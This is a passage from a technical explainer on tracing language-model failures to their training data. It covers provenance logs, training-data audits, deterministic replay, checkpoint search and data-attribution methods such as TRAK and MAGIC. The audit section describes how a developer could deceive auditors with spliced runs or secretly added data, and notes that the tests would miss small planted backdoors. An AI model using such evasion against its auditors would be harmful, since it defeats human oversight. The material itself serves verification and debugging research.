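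Flor saves checkpoints adaptively so that recording adds little computation to training. Most of the extra computation happens later, and only when the developer replays the run to answer a question. The new log describes the original run only if the replay computes the same numbers, which is difficult on large clusters of processors. Replay also requires most of the information listed in the table at the start of this section, since a different data order or a missing optimiser state would make it a different run.

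Developers usually need records from more than one run. The chatbot's developers may want to know the probability of "mg" in each of their last five models, even though the training scripts never logged it. *Flow with FlorDB* (2024) describes an extension of Flor that keeps every version of the code automatically and inserts a new log statement into the older versions. The extension presents the results in a table with a column for each log statement, so the developers can compare the five models.

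### From a record to a list of suspects

Records of many runs can also help developers decide where to look for the cause of a failure. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) presents MLDebugger, which looks for the smallest combination of settings that explains why some runs failed. If every run with filter version 12 gave the wrong dose and every run with version 11 gave the right one, whatever the learning rate, then "filter version = 12" is a sufficient explanation. MLDebugger can also find explanations that involve a range of values, such as a learning rate above some threshold.

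Past runs alone can't separate two settings that always changed together, so someone may still have to run the missing combination.

In *DeepFix*, Seydou and Sharma (2026) describe a tool that uses language models to read the records. It runs up to 80 checks on a dataset and a model, then passes the results to several agents, which propose causes and rank them. In a consulting project on measuring food waste from photographs, 75% of the labels in the test set did not occur in the training set. The distributions of blue intensity in the two sets' photographs also differed by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool's diagnosis was that the data had been split badly and the photographs had been taken under different conditions.

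Both diagnoses seem plausible, but the checks had found the mismatches before any agent read them. Seydou and Sharma haven't yet compared the tool with simpler rules or with a person reading the same output. They plan a larger study. They also warn that the agents can make things up, so a human still has to review the results.

### What outsiders can trace

Few people outside a company see records like these. An early exception was Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released in 2023. EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training and the exact order of the training data. If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, an outsider can therefore look up the text that the model trained on in between.

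Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) needed the order of the training data for their experiments in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They measured how well successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters predicted different pieces of that data. They found that a model does unusually well on the text it has just trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues.

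Newer models with many training stages, such as Olmo 3, need longer records. For each stage, an outsider would need the training data, the order in which it was used, and the checkpoints. For reinforcement learning, they would also need the sampled answers and the grader.

Most developers of closed models publish nothing comparable. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that they tend to make general claims about their data that nobody can verify, especially for fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore see least of the stages where OpenAI and Anthropic located the causes of several recent failures, namely sycophancy, goblins and answers in the wrong language.

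### Missing entries and false ones

Some gaps in the record exist because saving everything takes too much storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter occupies 2 bytes. A common type of optimiser also keeps two running averages per parameter, which add 56 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. A thousand checkpoints containing both the parameters and the averages would fill 70 terabytes. A team can save fewer checkpoints, but then it has to replay longer stretches of training to find when a failure appeared.

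Privacy and licences create other gaps. A hospital may allow a company to train on its records but not to pass them on, and a licence may require the company to delete a text after some time. The company can keep hashes of the deleted material, so that someone who still has the original document can confirm that it was in the training data. But nobody can tell from a hash that the document contained a wrong dose.

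Synthetic data, which developers produce with other models, can make an error impossible to trace to its source. If a model wrote the chatbot's practice conversations, the record should include that model's version, the prompts and the sampling settings. Even then, the chatbot's developers can't trace an error past that model unless its developer has also kept and shared a record. Without that record, if the model learned the wrong dose from its own training data, the chatbot's developers can see which conversations repeat the error but not where it started.

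Records can also be false. A script may log the wrong version by accident, or a company may hide data that it had no right to use. W3C's PROV helps somewhat with accidental errors because it can also record where the provenance records themselves came from, such as who wrote an entry, but dishonest developers could falsify that too.

Choi and colleagues propose a method called proof-of-training-data for checking a developer's training records. The developer gives an auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with each other. Repeating the entire run would cost too much, so the auditor uses three cheaper methods.

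One is to retrain a short segment. The auditor starts from checkpoint W₀, trains on the data that the developer claims to have used next, and compares the result Ŵ with the developer's next checkpoint W₁:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the parameters moved during the segment. It is rarely zero because of small differences between processors, so the auditor accepts any error below a tolerance.

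Retraining is still too expensive to do everywhere. For the other segments, the auditor can use the effect that showed up in Pythia. The memorisation of an example d by a checkpoint W is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

Suppose the average loss on held-out examples stays at 3.2 during a segment of training, while the loss on one leaflet falls from 3.1 to 2.8. The leaflet's memorisation, which is the gap between the two losses, has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. If the leaflets that the developer lists for a segment show no such rise on average, the model probably didn't train on them during that segment.

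A cleverer cheat might look for a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints. To prevent this, the developer has to compute the random seed from the data themselves:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings, and r is a small random number the developer chooses. The seed fixes both the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of one example gives a different seed and an unrelated order, which the checkpoints will no longer match.

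The researchers tested the methods mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They caught transcripts that spliced two runs together and transcripts with invented checkpoints. When they secretly added data to a single segment, the parameters changed by a suspiciously large amount, and retraining the segment exposed the mismatch. This worked with as little as 5% extra data if the added data was computer code rather than more of the same kind of text. The new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting the computation for any segments the auditor retrains.

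These tests are better at detecting large deceptions than small errors. The researchers say the tests miss small additions of data, such as a few copyrighted texts or a planted backdoor, so they would probably also miss a handful of bad leaflets. The auditor needs access to confidential data and parameters, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to share them. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute a seed from answers the model hasn't written yet. An auditor could therefore confirm most of the data used in the chatbot's first two training stages, but couldn't use the full protocol on the third, where the dose error arose.

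## Can a training run be replayed to find where it went wrong?

Auditors who retrain a segment under Choi and colleagues' protocol have to accept small errors, because two runs with the same code, data and seed often end with slightly different parameters. Developers testing a suspected cause can tolerate less error, since they could mistake the effect of a rounding difference for the effect of their change.

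### Why the same run gives different results

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, keeps about 16 decimal digits. Around 10^16 the numbers it can hold are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16 and the 1 is lost:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

The order of the additions changes the result because the computer rounds each sum. Models mostly train with 32, 16 or fewer bits per number, so their sums lose digits much sooner than 64-bit sums would.

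GPUs, the processors that do most training, add up a long list of numbers by giving parts of it to many cores and then combining the partial sums. In some programs, each core adds its partial sum to the total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called atomic addition. The order of the additions then depends on which cores finish first, which can change from one run to the next.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces why language models answer the same question differently, even when the software always picks the most likely token, to changes in the number of requests that the server processes together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the cores busy. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.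 Many people attribute the differences to atomic additions, but producing an answer usually involves none, and multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same result every time.

Training has this problem and several more. Common kernels for attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different tokens, do use atomic additions when they compute gradients. Large runs also divide the work among many GPUs, and changing how it is divided changes the order of addition. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, compared an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs with the same model on four. Some of its predictions changed before any training, and 18 times as many changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

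Some differences are much larger than rounding errors. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that the same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. With conventional data-loading software, changing the number of machines can also change the order of the batches.

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which makes a computation repeatable on the same machine. PyTorch guarantees this only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). For a model that is answering questions rather than being trained, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the way work is divided among GPUs stay the same. A team can probably meet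 such conditions if it investigates a failure within weeks on the original cluster, but it can't once it has moved to newer hardware.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines Lab addresses this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Suppose attention sums over 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 to use four free cores, but in a fuller batch it would use fewer cores and larger pieces. A batch-invariant kernel always cuts after every 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however many cores are free.

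To test this, the company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without these kernels and 55 seconds with them. The engineers then improved the attention kernel, which cut the time to 42 seconds.

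These results matter for reinforcement learning, where one program generates the answers and another recomputes the probability of each token to work out the update. If the two programs' probabilities differ, the update is slightly wrong. In one of the company's experiments, a run with no correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. A run in which the probabilities matched bit for bit went smoothly, but so did one that used a standard correction, so exact agreement wasn't necessary to prevent the collapse.

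### Repeating a run on someone else's hardware

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) consider a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company added something to the data. An auditor can repeat the training and compare the results, but only if different GPUs compute the same numbers.

In their method, the trainer and the auditor both compute in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as a layer. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes the disagreement. It fails when the exact result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if they were rounding to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU computed 2.4999 while the auditor's computed 2.5001, the trainer would get 2 and the auditor would get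 3. The trainer therefore logs rounding directions, and the auditor follows the log, which in this example means rounding down to 2.

When a value is very close to its rounded result, the trainer logs "ignore" instead of a rounding direction, because copying the direction could give the auditor a different result. For example, if the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both should round to 2. The trainer rounds down to get 2, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 1.

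The researchers tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2 with 117 million, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer and auditor ended with exactly the same parameters for every pair of GPU types. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the logged directions per step. Every test used single GPUs, and the researchers left training on many GPUs to future work.

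If the results don't match, the auditor can find the first step at which the runs differ without comparing every step. Both parties hash their checkpoints, then hash the hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole run. If the top hashes differ, the parties compare the two hashes below, follow the first one that differs, and repeat until they reach a checkpoint that matches followed immediately by one that doesn't.

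### Exact replay of larger runs

By 2026, several groups had made exact replay work at more realistic sizes. The most complete example is OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters from the company Gensyn. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs, and anyone can replay any step of the training on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor. To make this possible, they fixed the order of every sum, including the sums across machines, and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of machines. Gensyn released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

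Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard PyTorch, depending on the number of machines. Largely for this reason, the model was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averaged 50.1 across ten benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2. A single GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about a day to replay the 100 steps between two checkpoints, based on the speed that Donaghy and colleagues report for one machine with eight GPUs.

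Rhyner and colleagues avoid much of this overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. Their system, CertiSum, works with 4-bit numbers, whose products have so few digits that a 32-bit total can often hold their sum without rounding. A sum without rounding is the same in every order. CertiSum quickly checks whether a result is certain to be exact, and recomputes it exactly if not. For operations that seldom pass the check, it uses exact arithmetic from the start. After 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model had identical parameters on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training with large inputs, and up to 77.3% longer with small ones. But 200 steps is a tiny fraction of a real pretraining run, and the method relies on number formats that many developers don't use.

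Repeating a run on the same type and number of GPUs adds much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models.

| System | What can change without affecting the result | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing | 2% more time | Not given by Rhyner and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size, when the model answers questions | 1.6 times the time | 235 billion parameters |
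| Logged rounding | Type of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times the time for the trainer | 117 million parameters |
| OPEN-1B | Type and number of processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time | 1.6 billion parameters |
| CertiSum | Division among GPUs, and AMD or NVIDIA | 11.8% to 77.3% more time | 8 billion parameters for exact replay |

The costs aren't strictly comparable, because each group measured against a different baseline.

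At least one developer of very large models now trains this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, later training and serving, with "minimal performance overhead". The developers give debugging as one of their reasons. They had to rewrite the kernels for attention and several other operations, so a team that turns on an existing deterministic mode instead may lose more speed. For attention, such a mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, according to *DASH* (2026), which presents a faster way to schedule the same work.

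Fine-tuning is easier to replay than pretraining because it is much shorter. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a verifier checked selected steps in the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, where training changed only a small set of added parameters. It replayed 34 steps from saved checkpoints and rejected the run at step 35, in under seven minutes. This is fast enough that companies could use it on the training stages where many failures in deployed models seem to arise.

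### Searching the checkpoints

Developers can use the auditor's search to find when a failure began by testing the model's behaviour instead of comparing hashes. Suppose the third stage of the chatbot's training lasted 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. The model gives the right dose at the start and the wrong one at the end. The developers test the checkpoint in the middle, keep the half that begins with a right answer and ends with a wrong one, and repeat.

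| Checkpoint tested | Dose | Failure began between |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Right | 50,000 and 100,000 |
| 75,000 | Wrong | 50,000 and 75,000 |
| 62,000 | Right | 62,000 and 75,000 |
| 68,000 | Wrong | 62,000 and 68,000 |
| 65,000 | Wrong | 62,000 and 65,000 |
| 63,000 | Right | 63,000 and 65,000 |
| 64,000 | Wrong | 63,000 and 64,000 |

Each test halves the number of remaining intervals, so searching 100 intervals takes about seven tests (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). The developers then replay up to 1,000 steps from checkpoint 63,000, testing the model as they go, to find the exact step. They should compare the logits for "mg" and "µg" rather than read one sampled answer, because an unlucky sample would send the search into the wrong half. To replay those steps, they also need the answers the model wrote during them, or a way to regenerate those answers exactly.

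The search assumes that a failure, once present, stays present. This is safe for the auditor, because two runs with different parameters almost never become identical again. But a model can learn a wrong dose, lose it and learn it again. Suppose the chatbot gave the wrong dose from step 20,000 to step 30,000, and then again from step 63,500. At step 50,000 it gives the right dose, so the developers discard the first half of the run and never see the earlier episode. They correctly find that the dose went from right to wrong at step 63,500, but if a batch of bad reference answers around step 20,000 caused the error, they will be looking at the wrong data.

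Testing all 100 checkpoints avoids this mistake, and it takes very little compute when the test is a single question about a dose. The binary search is better saved for tests that are slow or need human judges. Even a full scan misses failures that appear and disappear between one checkpoint and the next.

A gradual change causes a different problem. If the probability of "mg" climbs steadily from 5% at step 40,000 to 51% at step 63,500, the search will stop at the step where "mg" overtakes "µg", although nothing special happened there. With a threshold of 20%, the search would have pointed to a much earlier step. A plot of the probability over the whole run would show the steady climb.

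### Whether the data are to blame

Suppose the dose changes abruptly at step 63,412. The batch the model trained on at that step may not explain the change by itself, because the size and direction of a training step depend on the parameters as well as the batch. The same batch can therefore be harmful at one checkpoint and harmless at another.

A model with a single parameter θ is enough to show this. It predicts y as θ·x, and its loss is ½(θx − y)², so the gradient is (θx − y)·x. The learning rate is 0.1. Both examples in the table are correctly labelled, and θ = 1 fits both exactly.

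| θ before the step | After training on x = 10, y = 10 | After training on x = 1, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.18 |

When the parameter starts at 1.2, the first example produces an error of 2 and a gradient of 20, and the step of 0.1 × 20 = 2 moves the parameter far past its target. When the parameter starts at 1, the same example leaves it unchanged. Someone who looked only at the bad step would wrongly blame the example. Lowering the learning rate would also have prevented the damage.

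The chatbot's developers can run the same comparison. They train an earlier checkpoint on the suspicious batch, and they train the checkpoint just before the failure on other batches. If the suspicious batch makes the chatbot give the wrong dose from both checkpoints, they have good reason to inspect its contents. If almost any batch does so from the later checkpoint, the model was already close to failing and the cause came earlier in training. If the failure requires both that batch and that checkpoint, changing either will prevent it, and the developers have to decide which one is defective.

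Many teams don't make this comparison because they just want training to continue. When Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, their software skipped five steps whenever the gradient became too large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Smaller jumps were more common, and the researchers suspect that batches with very repetitive text caused them. They don't report feeding any of these batches to a different checkpoint, although their system would make it easy.

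They investigated a worse problem more thoroughly in an earlier attempt at training the model, when the gradients in its first block of layers exploded after about 2,000 training steps. The team replaced one possible cause at a time, including the learning rate, the attention kernel and the software that selects the data, but the problem disappeared only when they replaced the layers that stored their weights in 8 bits with 16-bit ones. The 8-bit layers rounded each weight to a multiple of a step size, which the model learned during training, and the researchers concluded that this step size had drifted until it was larger than the range of the weights. They then had the software recompute the step size from the weights at every training step, and the gradients stayed stable. Together, the two interventions are strong evidence that the cause was in the training procedure, though someone who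 had found only the training step where the gradients exploded might have started by reading the text in that batch.

### Errors that nobody notices

Developers search the checkpoints only once they know something is wrong. During the training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the weights on different GPUs drifted apart while the loss still looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took ten days to notice the problem and another four to diagnose and fix it. The drift had also made checkpoints invalid, which would have left few usable ones to search.

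Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such silent errors during training. It learns rules from healthy runs and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. For a run like BLOOM's, a useful rule would be that copies of the same weight on different GPUs must be equal after every step. Each alarm includes the broken rule, which gives developers a place to start looking.

The University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025) reports that the tool TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 silent errors that researchers had reproduced from real training projects. It detected them within a single training iteration, while existing methods caught only two. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Because the researchers chose the 20 errors, the result doesn't estimate what share of errors the tool would catch in other training runs.

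False alarms are the main risk of learning rules from examples. If all the healthy runs happened to use the same batch size, TrainCheck could treat that size as a requirement and flag a run that uses a different one. Over weeks of training, even a low rate of false alarms could lead developers to ignore the tool.

*TTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares the intermediate values in a training program with those in a trusted reference program. Rounding makes the two programs differ slightly even if both are correct, so the system calculates how large a difference rounding could explain and treats anything larger as a likely bug.

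Neither tool is likely to detect the chatbot's wrong dose if it comes from bad reference answers, because the training software would be working correctly on incorrect data.

### Faulty processors

Sometimes a processor produces wrong results without reporting an error, even though the software and the data are both fine. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists it among the failures whose causes are hard to locate. Some defective GPUs fail only on particular training data, so they can pass a standard hardware test.

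ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, uses a tool called SDCHunter to find GPUs that silently corrupt data. The tool replays the exact work and data that triggered the failure. If healthy GPUs always give identical results for the same work, a GPU that gives a different result must be defective. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that the tool has dealt with 40 incidents of silent data corruption in the company's production training.

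## Can a failure be traced to particular training examples?

If the processors and training software work correctly, developers who can replay a run still have to find out which training data caused the failure. Suppose this time the chatbot starts giving the wrong dose during fine-tuning on 20,000 conversations written by doctors. Counterfactual retraining could show whether any one conversation was responsible, but testing them all would take 20,000 fine-tuning runs. Training-data attribution is meant to estimate the results of those runs without doing them.

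The developers first need a number that measures the failure. A natural choice is the logit for "mg" minus the logit for "µg", which is positive when the chatbot prefers the wrong unit. Call this number f(θ), where θ stands for the parameters after fine-tuning on all n conversations, and let θ₋z be the parameters after the same fine-tuning without conversation z. The quantity to estimate is

f(θ₋z) − f(θ).

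If it is strongly negative, fine-tuning without z would have pushed the chatbot towards the right unit.

### The influence function

Statisticians had long used influence functions to estimate such effects when *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought them into machine learning. The method calculates how fast f changes as z is given slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to zero weight.

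Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n examples. Now subtract ε times the loss on z from that average. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1/n the example z drops out completely. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters θ_ε satisfy

(gradient of the average loss at θ_ε) − ε ∇ℓ(z) = 0.

The gradient of the average loss was zero at the old parameters θ. For a small move away from θ, it grows to roughly H(θ_ε − θ), where H describes how quickly the gradient changes. Solving for the move gives θ_ε − θ ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z). Setting ε = 1/n and multiplying by the effect of each parameter on f gives the estimate:

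f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It points in the direction that makes the model worse at z, which is roughly where the parameters go when z no longer holds them back.
- H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows large moves in directions where the training data resist weakly and small moves where they resist strongly.
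- ∇f(θ) lists how much f changes when each parameter rises slightly. The ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
- 1/n is the share of z in the average loss.

The mean of a few numbers is a simple trained model. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x, the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. To estimate how θ would change without the 10, we set f = θ, so ∇f = 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated change is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a predicted mean of 2.5, compared with the actual mean of 2 for the remaining numbers.

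The estimate falls short because it assumes that removing the 10 leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged, although the 10 supplied a quarter of that curvature. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers it would be 99.9% of the true change.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore approximate the product H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) without writing out H.

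### TracIn and TRAK

The method TracIn avoids the Hessian altogether. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow how the loss on a test example changes whenever the model trains on z. One plain training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), and this lowers the loss on the test example by about η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints:

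score(z) = Σ η ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z)

The chatbot's developers could use the wrong answer, "50 milligrams", as the test example. Suppose the model had two parameters and the developers saved two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the gradients are (2, −1) for the wrong answer and (3, 0) for conversation z, so their dot product is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 6. At the second, the gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and their dot product is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score is 0.1 × (6 + 1) = 0.7. The score is positive, so training on z seems to have made the wrong answer more likely.

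The ideal form of TracIn uses every training step rather than a few checkpoints. It also assumes that each step trains on a single example with plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic because training on one example at a time would be far too slow.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the influence function but applies it to a simplified copy of the model. Near the final parameters, a network's output changes almost in proportion to small changes in the parameters. Park and colleagues therefore replace the network with a logistic regression, the kind of model Alice trained on her pictures of cars. The regression's input for each example is that example's gradient.

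These gradients are as long as the list of parameters, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix that shortens it to a manageable length. A gradient with a billion entries might shrink to a few thousand. The shortened lists, φ, nearly preserve the products between gradients, which is all the method needs. The score of z is then

φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p),

where Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all training examples and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for z. The table ΦᵀΦ plays the part of the Hessian and is small enough to invert. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty gets a score close to zero.

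TRAK averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Park and colleagues do this partly to handle duplicates, such as the two leaflet collections with the same wrong dose. A random half of the data often contains only one of them, so its effect on the model trained on that half becomes visible. Chakarov and colleagues used alternative labellings of Alice's pictures for a similar purpose.

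### Comparing scores with real retraining

Researchers test whether such scores are predictive by retraining models. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, they draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record the true value of f. They also predict f for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the true values. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

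Adding the scores of individual examples can wrongly predict the effect of removing them together. In the example with the mean, the influence function predicts that removing the 3 would raise the mean by 0.25 and removing the 10 would lower it by 1.5. Adding these changes predicts a mean of 2.75 without either number, but the mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5. Removing the 3 raises the mean if the 10 is still there, but lowers it if the 10 has already been removed.

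The score depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. Because the subsets are random, a high score is also limited evidence that a method is useful for debugging. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 conversations contain the wrong dose. A random 1% of the data, or 200 conversations, will include none of those 20 about 82% of the time. A method could therefore earn a high score by predicting the effects of ordinary conversations well, yet be wrong about the 20 that contain the wrong dose.

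On this measure, Park and colleagues found that TRAK did about as well as a method that needs tens of thousands of trained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. They tested it on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to match questions with answers. Influence functions and TracIn did much worse.

### Training that developers can differentiate

How well attribution works depends partly on choices developers make before training. TracIn needs checkpoints from throughout the run, so a team that kept only the finished model can't use it properly. TRAK can use several checkpoints from one run instead of several separately trained models, which saves most of the computation.

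Replayable training matters even more. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the average squared error of any prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

E stands for the average over random seeds. A better attribution method can reduce the error in the first term. The second term comes from differences between seeds, such as the starting parameters or the order of the data, and no method can attribute it to the data. If the developers fix the starting parameters, the order and every other random choice, the second term is zero. The method then predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different data. The chatbot's developers want that prediction because their patients are complaining about this model.

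Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must have a small and steady effect. If lowering a conversation's weight by 1% changes f by 0.01, lowering it by 2% should change f by about 0.02. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training routines aren't smooth, and that no method that adds up scores can predict their results well. Developers can often make a routine smooth with small changes. For their language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the optimiser, because without it the derivatives became enormous.

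With these conditions in place, their method, MAGIC, can compute the influence function exactly instead of approximating it with a Hessian. It treats the entire training run as one long formula and differentiates it with an algorithm called REPLAY:

1. Compute how much f would change if each final parameter changed slightly.
2. Load the parameters, optimiser state and batch of the last training step. Compute how much f would have changed, through this step, if each example in the batch had had a little more weight.
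3. Work out how much f would change if each parameter had been slightly different before that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the previous training step, and continue back to the beginning.
5. Add up the contributions of each example over all the steps in which it appeared.

A run with one parameter and three steps shows why it helps to go through every step. The parameter θ starts at 0, the loss is again ½(θ − x)², and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway to x, the number it trains on. Let f be the final value of θ.

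| Step | Trains on | θ after the step | Movement | Share that survives to the end | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 0.25 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The step on 10 moved θ by 5, but each later step halved the effect of the steps before it, so only 1.25 of that movement is left. If we skip the first step and repeat the other two, θ ends at 1.25 instead of 2.5, a difference that matches the last column. TracIn would attribute the full movement of 5 to the 10, because it records each change as it happens and does not track how later training alters it.

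Storing the complete state of the model at every step would take too much space. REPLAY keeps only a few states at a time and recomputes the others as needed, so the pipeline must repeat its steps exactly.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random parts of the training data and retraining. With 1% dropped, its linear datamodelling score was 0.96 for a small image classifier, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, while the other two were off by orders of magnitude. Its scores fell as more data was dropped, up to the 20% maximum tested, because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change in the training examples' weights, which is less accurate for larger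 removals.

Explaining a single output with MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For the image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every output, so its total compute grows with the number of outputs, while that of TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly the same.

The results are strong, but they come from a favourable setting. Ilyas and Engstrom only fine-tuned the language models. For Gemma-2B, they trained a small set of added parameters on about 300,000 examples, and they fine-tuned the smaller model, GPT-2, on 4,608 chunks of text. Nobody has shown that a full pretraining run can be made smooth enough. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis, but this leaves out any data used in those steps. They also tested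 MAGIC by predicting the loss on ordinary test questions after random removals, and didn't plant a fault to check whether MAGIC would find it.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Ilyas, repeated the experiment with several seeds in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* and largely confirmed the scores. They also developed SPELL, a method for explaining many outputs with less computation. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of outputs. SPELL picks a limited number of these sums and uses them to estimate the influence on each output. The table gives the linear datamodelling scores for explaining 500 outputs.

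| Model | Backward passes | 1% of data removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| | 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| | 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Language model, 92 million parameters | 50 (SPELL) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| | 100 (SPELL) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | 500 (MAGIC) | 0.995 | 0.996 |

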